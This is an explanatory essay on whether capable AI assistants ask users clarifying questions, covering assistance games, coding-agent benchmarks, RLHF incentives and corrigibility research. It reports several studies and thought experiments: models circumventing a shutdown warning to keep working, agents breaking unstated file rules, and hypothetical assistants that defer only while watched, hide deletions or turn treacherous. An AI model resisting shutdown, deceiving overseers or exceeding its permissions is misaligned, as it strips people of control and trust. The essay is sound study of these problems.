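People often work out what they want as they go. Lawrence Chan, who interned in Russell's group at Berkeley in 2017, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that he and his colleagues found it very odd for the theory to assume that people know their own reward function. Nobody can be sure, for example, whether they like durian before tasting it. Chan and his colleagues studied a game in which the human discovers her preferences by trying things, so the assistant has to form beliefs about her beliefs. The exact methods of the time couldn't handle this game, so the team trained a neural network instead.

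*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single hidden θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can be added, dropped or revised during a conversation. The paper calls this an open-universe assistance game. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "vanilla cake for 12" and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

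Exact calculation is infeasible here, so Ma and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely different sets of goals are. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. The more likely set in a pair gets 2 win points and the other gets 2 loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets 1 win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets 1 loss point. A set's estimated chance of winning is its win points divided by its total points, so a set with 3 win points and 2 loss points has an estimate of 3/5. The assistant acts on sets whose estimate is high and based on enough comparisons. It also receives a list of the doubtful sets so that it can discuss them with the user.

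Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. Language models played the users and judged the results, and the researchers checked these judgements against people's. The assistant matched users' wishes better than assistants that kept no explicit list of goals.

Writing goals in words partly solves the problem of missing features. If a manager says that a court has told her not to move any files, the assistant can add that as a goal even though no designer foresaw it. But she has to say it, or the language model has to guess it. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the estimates are optimal, and nothing in the method ensures that the points are accurate probabilities, which the theorems on deference need. Counting goals is also crude, because an assistant that satisfied nine minor goals and broke the one about the court order would score nine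 out of ten.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids the problem by not estimating goals, on the ground that a slightly wrong reward function can lead to disaster. The assistant instead tries to increase the person's influence over the future. It would probably be slow to delete a folder, since that removes an option, but it also has little reason to find out whether the manager wants the folder gone.

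### Several people with different preferences

People in an office have conflicting preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study an assistant that serves several people. Its designer has to choose how to combine their rewards, for example by adding them up or by considering only the person who is worst off. Even after that choice, the game is not fully cooperative, because the assistant maximises the combined reward while each person wants to maximise her own. A person may therefore do better by misleading the assistant.

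Suppose five people share the drive. The assistant watches how they file things by hand and then adopts the most popular order for everyone. Two people file by client and two by project. The fifth, an accountant, gets 0.6 a week if the files are in date order, 0.4 if they are sorted by client and nothing if they are sorted by project. If she files by date, as she prefers, client and project tie, and the assistant chooses between them by coin toss, which gives her 0.2 a week on average. If she pretends to prefer sorting by client, client wins and she gets 0.4 a week. Over two weeks of filing by hand and fifty weeks of automatic filing, she gets 2 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.2 = 11.2 if she files honestly and 2 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.4 = 20.8 if she pretends.

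Fickinger and colleagues show that this problem has no general solution when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the assistant does afterwards. They use Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting to show that, if the assistant's choice involves no chance, at least one person's best strategy depends on what the others do unless there are only two possible outcomes or one person decides everything. In a small simulated world, they also found that a person could steer a standard inverse reinforcement learning program by taking a route that didn't match her preferences. Whether this helped her depended on what the other person wanted.

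Misleading the assistant has a drawback for the accountant, though, because she has to put up with the way she files while she pretends. If she files by hand for twenty weeks and filing is then automatic for ten, she earns 14 by being honest and only 12 by pretending. Fickinger and colleagues use this effect in a game where people take turns controlling a robot and each earns the reward from her own choices. Longer demonstrations make lying less attractive, but they also delay when the robot starts working for everybody.

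The argument for the off switch is also weaker when the assistant serves several people. With one rational human, a "stop" shows that the action is bad for the person whose reward the assistant shares. If the accountant says "stop", the assistant learns only that the action is bad for her, and it may have good reason to continue for the other four.

### Whether the framework matters for deep learning

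Chan writes that hardly anyone in AI safety built on his paper because assistance games never caught on. By 2022, the standard method was to train a reward model on people's preferences and then use it to train a network. He calls this "a much cruder form" of what the theory had proposed, with no human acting alongside the AI. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

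Other sceptics make the more basic objection that nobody knows how to make sure training produces a program that reasons as assistance games require. Deep learning searches through an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well in training. To get the safety that assistance games promise, that program would itself have to keep track of what people might want and narrow down the possibilities by watching them. The off-switch theorem describes an agent that already reasons this way, so it doesn't help anyone build one.

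Defenders reply that assistance games address the question of what an AI system should do, and deep learning the question of how to get it to do that, so developers can use deep learning to solve assistance games. One defender nevertheless considers the second question more urgent and now spends most of his time on it. Defenders can also point out that today's chatbots work much more like assistants than like independent agents, as the theory recommended, although research on assistance games probably had little influence on this.

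AssistanceZero supports the defenders on one point. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the network choose its actions directly, it did just as well, so the network had learned the helpful behaviour in training. But they had the blueprint of every house and could score every block exactly. Nobody has such an exact record of what an office manager wants, and for chatbots they propose using another language model as the judge, working from a written description. The study also tested the network only on houses like those it was trained on, so it does not show whether the network would accept corrections in a very different situation.

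Assistance games have had little testing in products so far. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet applied them to modern language-model agents, and Laidlaw and colleagues listed training chatbots as future work. The questions that chatbots were already asking users must have come from other kinds of training.

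## Why language-model assistants ask, or do not

Today's language-model assistants are highly capable and sometimes ask questions, though developers have built few if any of them as assistance games. They are therefore useful evidence on whether a capable AI would ask of its own accord. If capability were enough, more capable models should ask more often about unclear requests, similarly capable models should ask at similar rates, and training models to ask should make little difference.

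Most of the evidence comes from coding, because automatic tests can show whether a program does what the user wanted. Researchers take a task that a model can do with complete instructions, remove a necessary detail from the instructions, and see whether the model asks for it.

### Similar skill, different habits

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 500 software problems that programmers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A language model rewrote each report as a short summary that left out most of the detail. The agent received either the full report or the summary, and could question a second model, which had the full report and played the user. An agent that judged well when to ask would ask questions when it received a summary but not when it received a full report.

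The instructions came in several versions. The mildest told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. The six models asked this often in their first three turns:

| Model | Summary, mild instruction | Full report, mild instruction | Summary, strong instruction | Full report, strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
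| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows best support the capability claim. Sonnet 4 is the successor to Sonnet 3.5 and a much better programmer, and under the mild instruction it asked about the summaries three times as often. But Qwen 3 Coder does about as well as Sonnet 4 on the original 500 problems, and it never asked. It was able to ask, though. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions compulsory in another experiment, it asked about six per problem and got slightly more information from the simulated user than Sonnet 4 did with four.

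Llama 3.1 asked about clear reports as often as vague ones, so a high rate of asking proves little by itself. Despite its skill at programming, Deepseek-v2 asked less when the instructions encouraged asking more strongly. The summaries were also vaguer than most of the unclear reports that real programmers write, which tend to include an error message or some code, so the missing information should have been easy to notice.

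Newer models show the same unevenness. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 coding and database tasks and had trained annotators put three to five gaps in each. One database request, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could call a tool that gave the missing fact only if the question was about one of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost always failed it without the tool, so lucky guesses could not explain much. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

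| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
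| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

Skill at a task was a poor guide to skill at asking. On the database tasks, the four models scored within five percentage points of each other when they had full information, but the share of gaps they asked about ranged from 14% to 61%. On the coding tasks, Gemini was far ahead with full information but solved fewer tasks than Claude when it had to ask.

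Knowing a lot can even discourage questions. No model asked about more than half of the gaps in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because the models know ordinary programming practice so well that they fill a gap with whatever programmers usually do. Databases have more quirks of their own, which makes it a little easier to notice that something is missing.

Many gaps in a request also become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look inside the database, but 11% when it had only the request. For example, a model asked to "clean up the shared drive" may see immediately that the phrase has two meanings, but it won't know that one folder belongs to a court case until it opens the folder.

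Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. In 45% of the Claude failures that it classed as alignment failures, Claude had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often went wrong earlier, by forming a false belief and never noticing a gap in their understanding. Better understanding would fix only the second problem, so greater capability alone does not ensure that a model will ask.

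### What an answer is worth, and when

Models that do ask usually perform much better. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in which an agent works with other software, then gave some agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. With two pieces missing, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google solved 36–44% of the tasks without the tool and 66–81% with it. They had solved at least 87% of the original tasks.

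A vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out, because the agents took the phrase to mean something definite and carried on. Pu and colleagues suggest that a missing detail is easier to notice. This is a problem for the office manager, since people who write "clean up" usually think they have said what they want.

Agents can also manage without some of the missing information. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each altered task to see which gaps caused failure and which the agents could reliably fill themselves. An agent is right not to ask when it can find the answer itself, and stronger models can do this more often. In the Ambig-SWE tests, for instance, the Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. A drop in how often models ask questions might therefore reflect either better or worse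 judgement.

Timing matters as much as the decision to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took the choice away from the agents and supplied the missing fact at a fixed point in the work. Their reasoning is a version of the value of information. If a share C of the agent's work so far depends on the missing fact, then

value of the answer now ≤ value of the answer at the start × (1 − C),

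since work done on a wrong assumption is wasted or has to be undone. On tool-use tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

| When the missing fact arrived | The goal was missing | A data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
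| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Knowing the goal from the start was worth 0.40. If three quarters of the work so far had depended on it, then by the formula a late answer would be worth 0.10 or less. Gulati and colleagues measured 0.10 at the 30% mark. An answer about where the data were kept lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some sources on their own. In coding tasks, learning a missing rule as late as the 90% mark still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. Some of these figures rest on only a handful of tasks, so their order is more reliable than their exact values.

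Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which every request was missing something and the agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, too late to help much with an unclear goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, as do Pu and colleagues. The label is hard to judge from the 52% alone, because every request was incomplete but the agents could have handled some of the gaps without asking.

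### When only a permission is missing

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separated two things that most of these tests run together: whether the agent finished the job, and whether it kept to the user's rules in doing so. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One was complete, and the others were vague or silent about the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent may open). Five models attempted every version through four different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions. Over 20,160 attempts, the averages for complete requests and for those with something left out were:

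| What the request left out | Finished the job | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually get stuck when they don't know the goal, but when they don't know the constraints, they finish as often as they otherwise would and break the constraints nearly every time. Marking them down for this is harsh, since nobody can follow a rule they haven't heard. But the agents could have asked whether they were allowed to open a protected file, and Huang and colleagues found that they seldom did.

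Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated indirectly how much asking would help. For each attempt in which the agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. For example, if agents asked questions in a quarter of attempts, all of those attempts failed, and the same systems succeeded 80% of the time with complete requests, the estimated gain would be 20 percentage points. By this method, the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when the constraints were missing.

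This pattern fits an assistant that asks when it can't continue. An assistant with a fixed objective would do the same. The one rewarded for each gigabyte, for example, would ask for a password but not whether the manager wanted the files gone. A more innocent explanation is that nothing in a request reminds the agent of a missing rule. Either way, the agents were least likely to ask when going ahead was easy and possibly unwelcome. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a related fault in agents that maintain running computer systems. Given harmless but vague instructions, agents built on different models consistently acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended.

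The AM-Bench results also show that how often an assistant asks depends on more than the model. With a harness called NullClaw, the five models asked in 26.6% of attempts on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of NullClaw. The same model could therefore seem cautious in one product and reckless in another. The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did best on complete requests but came fourth and fifth of the five when information was vague or missing.

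### How ratings can teach a model not to ask

One likely reason assistants ask so few questions is how developers train them. In RLHF, people usually compare single replies, and a question looks worse than a finished piece of work.

In the earlier case, 70% of the people who say "clean up" want their files sorted and 30% want some deleted. Suppose raters give 10 points to a reply that does what the person wanted, 0 to one that does the wrong job, and 5 to a question, because it does no harm but leaves the job undone. Sorting the files without asking then earns 7 points on average and asking earns 5, so training pushes the model to sort.

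If the raters see one more exchange before they score, asking always leads to the right job and earns 9, assuming they take off a point for the interruption. Sorting at once still earns 7 on average if nobody can undo a wrong guess. If the user can easily correct the mistake, and raters give 6 points to a job done properly at the second try, sorting at once earns an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Asking then has only a slight advantage, which is appropriate because information is less valuable when mistakes are easy to repair.

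*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) applied this idea to models that answer factual questions. Models trained on preferences that covered two turns of a conversation, with simulated users, did better than those trained on the usual one-turn preferences. The models could also learn to judge when a clarifying question was worth asking.

Trinh and colleagues later rewarded questions directly when they trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, on 120 of their tasks. The model gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and at the end gained the share of gaps it had uncovered. A model that found three of four gaps with five questions would get 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45, and one that never asked would get 0. On tasks it had not seen, the trained model asked better questions and solved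 more of the tasks. Training on databases also improved its questions about code, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of things to ask about databases.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, compared several kinds of training on one small model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model only wrote questions. A simulated user answered them, and a separate model, the same in every test, then tried to fix the software problem. Any difference in the results therefore came from the questions:

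| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Small model, trained only to copy example questions | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Small model, no reward for questions the user could answer | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Small model, no reward for asking about what matters most | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Small model, all rewards | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
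| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

The small model did about as well as GPT-5, a far more capable system, while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three problems out of 250. It learned very little from the example questions, and most of its improvement came from the rewards. On one problem, about stray spaces in a PDF, it asked for a screenshot of the faulty page. GPT-5 asked for a file of intermediate code and what technical kind of spaces it contained, questions few users could have answered.

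The small model was still worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that only a deep understanding of the code would reveal. The experiment tested which questions to ask but barely tested whether to ask at all, because the set-up called for questions before any work began.

### Questions in everyday use

Simulated users answer promptly and never get annoyed, so evidence from real users is also useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did.

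Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns against reading too much into it. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and some product features encourage it to consult the user. Complex tasks also give Claude more occasions to ask, so the rate of questions could double without any improvement in its judgement.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code stopped most often for these reasons:

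| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is clearly a request for clarification. Stopping for approval is deference, and offering a choice of approaches may be either. Any agent, whatever its objective, might ask for a password or a test result because it can't finish the job without it. Claude itself sorted the sessions to produce these figures, and nearly all Claude Code users are programmers.

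Users' habits also change with experience. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, but they were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. They seem to move from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in, which gives the agent more say over when to consult them.

### What developers tell their models

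Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and it urges other developers to do the same. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included a rule about clarifying questions since its first version. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the later wording as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and reports that it is a guideline, a type of rule that context can easily override.

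In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) uses almost the same example as the office manager's. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI says the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate. This fairly describes in words the conditions for asking, but it leaves the model to judge what is appropriate, and the models judged this badly in the tests. About five months after OpenAI published this version, Trinh and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked about roughly a quarter of the gaps it was given.

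Models seem better at keeping to limits that somebody has stated. With complete instructions, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested kept to the rules in 98.7% of attempts. But an agent can be good at keeping to stated limits and still fail to notice when one is missing.

### Capability, imitation and training

Comparisons between commercial models can't show why one asks more than another, because the models differ in too many ways at once. Sonnet 4 was a better programmer than Sonnet 3.5, but it also followed instructions better and had different training data. Anthropic trains Claude to ask, so Claude's lead on the database tasks could come from that training, greater capability or both.

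Language models may also ask questions because they imitate people. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including replies from colleagues and support staff who answer vague requests with questions. A model may therefore ask where a person would have asked, without estimating how useful the answer would be. Such a model would seem thoughtful on familiar kinds of request but might not on unfamiliar ones. The small model in *Asking What Matters* gained little from copying examples, which is slight evidence against imitation as the whole explanation. But another language model wrote those 3,000 examples, and they are a poor stand-in for everything people have written.

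Qwen 3 Coder's lack of questions is just as hard to interpret. It shows that being very good at programming doesn't always lead a model to ask. But its developers may have rewarded it for finishing tasks in a way that discouraged questions it would otherwise have asked, so one could still argue that capable models would ask if training didn't teach them not to.

Settling this would require training models of several sizes on the same text, with no reward for or against asking, and measuring how often each one asks about the same unclear requests. None of these studies did that. Their best-controlled comparisons hold the model fixed and change the training. These show that rewards can make a model ask better questions, but not how many questions a much more capable model would ask without such rewards.

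## Must asking be designed in?

No study so far isolates the effect of capability, so the case against expecting a capable AI to ask of its own accord rests mostly on an argument:

1. An agent asks only when asking serves its own objective.
2. Asking people what they want serves its objective only if the objective depends on what they want and is uncertain in ways that they can settle.
3. Greater capability improves an agent's beliefs and plans, but it doesn't give the agent's objective that form.
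4. So greater capability alone doesn't lead an agent to ask people what they want.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but critics can object to every one of them.

### Asking out of habit

Some systems may ask questions that serve no objective. A language model does this if it merely copies the people whose writing it learned from, which is more plausible given Neth's remark that nothing in a transformer obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Copying is probably the best reason to expect AI to ask unprompted, because nobody would have to design the habit and a more capable model should copy people's questions more accurately.

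So agents can ask even when asking doesn't serve their objective. But a habit of asking copied from people is a poor guide to when a question matters. People seldom ask about a request that looks clear to them, and an agent that copied them faithfully would stay silent then too.

The habit also has to survive the rest of the model's training. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward replies that score highly but penalise the model for drifting from what it would have said before. The best policy under this rule multiplies the old probability of each reply by exp(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model has learned from people to answer "clean up the shared drive" with a question 40% of the time, and otherwise sorts the files. With the earlier ratings of 5 for a question and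 an average of 7 for sorting, and τ at 1, the rate of asking falls to

0.4e⁵ / (0.4e⁵ + 0.6e⁷) ≈ 8%.

If the raters see one more exchange and give the question 9, the rate rises to 83%.

The premise should also allow that an agent may ask because training has given it the habit. The conclusion still holds, because capability alone provides neither the habit nor the objective. But training can produce asking that no one intended.

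### Asking to stay out of trouble

The assistant that earns a point for each gigabyte it frees has no reason to ask whether the manager wants the space, but it may have a good reason to ask her permission. Suppose that asking first lets it free 60 gigabytes a week, because she refuses the rest, and that deleting without asking frees 100. In each week that it deletes without asking, there is a probability q that she notices and revokes its access for good. With a discount factor of 0.9 a week, asking is worth 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600, and deleting without asking is worth 100/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)):

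| Weekly chance that she revokes its access (q) | Value of deleting without asking | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 182 | Asks |
| 10% | 526 | Asks |
| 5% | 690 | Deletes |
| 0% | 1,000 | Deletes |

As long as q is above about 7%, the assistant asks and accepts her refusals, and she can't tell it from one that wants to help her. It stops asking if q falls below that, which could happen if she goes on leave or if the assistant finds a way to hide its deletions or keep a spare password. A more capable assistant is more likely to find such a way. The assistant also stops asking in its last week on the job, when it has no future access to protect.

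*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem. An agent that maximises one goal will still judge every plan by that goal after it learns that its programmers meant to give it another. It therefore judges letting them change its goal to be a bad outcome, and has reason to resist or deceive them. In the worst case, it pursues the goal they intended until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, then switches to its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

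Such an agent would also ask worse questions. If it wants a "yes", it has reason to ask the manager whether it may "remove redundant items" without mentioning that these include her old project files.

LeCun expects overseers to keep such systems honest, and someone who agrees can reply that people respond to the same incentives. Firms file accurate accounts partly because auditors check them, and an assistant that always expects an audit will always ask. This is a fair defence of how people can manage weak systems, but with stronger ones the auditors have to keep up. Soares and colleagues add that a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

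Designers can also reward questions directly. Trinh and colleagues, for example, gave a model a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap. A system trained this way may ask what people want even if its objective doesn't depend on their wishes, so the second premise is also too strong. But both here and in the audit, somebody deliberately created the incentive to ask.

Even an agent whose objective does depend on people asks only about what its designers left open. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. This agent has good reason to find out whether people get more satisfaction from opiates or from stimulants, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

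### Could intelligence supply the objective?

The third premise separates an agent's intelligence from its goals. That separation is natural when programmers write the goal in code and build the intelligence around it, but language models aren't built that way. A model learns what "clean up" means from how people use the words, and when the manager gives it that instruction, the same network works out what she means and decides what to do. Its goal might therefore already refer to what she means and to the fact that she hasn't made it clear.

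The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives this view some support. He criticises a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, we can't infer from training how the agent will behave in new situations, and an agent that could either shut down or do many other things would probably not shut down. Thorstad replies that trained models don't generalise like this. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one. Similarly, a model that has learned to check with people about some unclear requests should check about others. In the model that Trinh and colleagues trained, the improvement in its questions about databases did carry over to code.

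This is a good reason to expect many language models to care, to some degree, about what people mean, but it attributes that care to training. If a model's goals refer to people's wishes, that is because of the text it learned from and the replies that raters preferred. A model trained to win at chess would not gain such goals by getting better at chess. The premise therefore holds as a claim about capability alone. It is much weaker as a forecast, because developers make language models more capable partly by training them on more human writing, which may improve their goals too.

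Thorstad also argues that an AI could have many goals at once, and that some concern for human wishes among them might be enough to make it stop when people urgently ask. He says that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't eat him. How much concern is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a share w of the assistant's objective is what deleting the folder of old project files is worth to the manager (+10 or, one time in five, −30), and the rest is a fixed reward of 10 for the space. If she says she needs the folder, deleting it is worth

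−30w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 40w

to the assistant. This is negative only if w is above 25%. Below that, no answer would change what the assistant does, so it never asks. Above it, asking is worth 8w − 2, which is 6 for an assistant that cares only about her interests and 2 for one that gives them half the weight.

If the folder holds the tax records and deleting it would cost her 3,000, the assistant will ask and accept a "no" as long as w is above about 0.3%. This supports Thorstad's point that an AI needn't share all of our values to avoid a catastrophe. But a small amount of concern protects people only when the AI has little to gain from the harm. If the assistant's other reward also grows, from 10 to 1,000, the threshold goes back up to 25%.

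In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later found that clearer instructions, or a reason for the shutdown, removed the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad sensibly concludes that the models were mostly finishing the task they had, and warns against drawing much from one study of one harmless task. Still, in this test the more capable models were not more deferential, and they deferred because of what people told them.

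A bolder objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover reasons to respect people's wishes, whatever goal it started with. Loosemore argues along these lines that an AI would notice that its goal might be a mistake and redesign itself. Critics answer that people know evolution gave them a taste for sex because it led to children, yet they feel no duty to serve that purpose and use contraception anyway. The agent that Soares and colleagues describe would likewise treat its programmers' intentions as one more fact about the world.

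That reply is convincing for an agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed objective, because nothing it learns can count against the objective. It is weaker for a system with many loosely held goals, which might revise them after reflection, as people sometimes do when they hear a good argument. But people who change their minds about how to treat others usually already cared about others or about being fair. Nobody has shown whether intelligence can produce such concern.

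### What assistance games do and don't prove

Assistance games show that a machine with a certain kind of objective would ask. This doesn't rule out that machines with other objectives would ask too.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) seem to claim more, since they describe uncertainty as necessary. They confirm the off-switch result that an assistant with no uncertainty has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. They add that if sending messages lowers the payoff, such an assistant has no reason to defer even to someone who never makes mistakes. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while three others that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes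 did.

These results apply to assistants that maximise the human's expected utility and can act, do nothing or defer. They don't cover a system that defers because its designers reward it for deferring, or one that asks out of habit. So uncertainty is necessary for this kind of assistant to ask, but the claim that any machine must be uncertain in order to ask remains unproven.

Assistance games also count against the idea that a more capable AI would ask more. Suppose there are 100 folders on the drive, of which the manager wants 80 gone (worth +10 each) and needs 20 (worth −30 each if deleted). A question about a folder costs 1. The assistant guesses from her emails whether she needs each folder, and asks only when the answer is worth more than 1:

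| How often its guesses are right | Questions asked | Needed folders deleted | Total value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100 | 0 | 700 |
| 90% | 26 | 2 | 714 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.2 on average | 786 |

The better the assistant is at predicting her, the less it asks and the more it is worth to her. So an assistant that asks nothing may be capable and care a great deal about what she wants, or it may be overconfident. If it believed its guesses were right 99% of the time but they were right only 90% of the time, it would ask nothing, delete two folders that she needs and leave eight that she doesn't. The total would be 660, less than she would get from the assistant that can't predict her at all and asks about everything.

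Benavoli and colleagues advise a person who values her role as supervisor not to penalise messages from the assistant. This is hard in an office, because she loses time answering them whether or not anyone counts it.

### Other ways to make a machine accept correction

People who worry most about shutdown have mostly tried to make machines accept it without relying on what the machines can learn from people. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI gains by taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead suggests making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

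Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this idea. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for ordinary work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The difficulty is deciding how much a shutdown should pay. Suppose the work is worth 10, there is a 30% chance that the programmers will press the button, and blocking the button uses up 1 unit of the work's value:

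- If a shutdown pays 0, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent blocks it.
- If a shutdown pays 20, leaving the button alone is worth 13 and making sure that someone presses it is worth nearly 20. The agent might even do harm in order to get itself shut down.
- If a shutdown pays exactly 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10, and any effort spent on the button is wasted.

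Utility indifference keeps the two cases equal whatever the agent does. After each possible first action, it adds to the shutdown reward

f = E[U_N if nobody presses the button] − E[U_S if somebody does].

The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any utility to change the chance of that happening. But Soares and colleagues found that it won't give up any utility to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software to run heavy machinery, and adding a feature that stops the machines when the agent shuts down would lower its utility by 0.01. If the machines don't stop, U_S falls by 1,000, but f rises by 1,000 to compensate, so the agent leaves the feature out.

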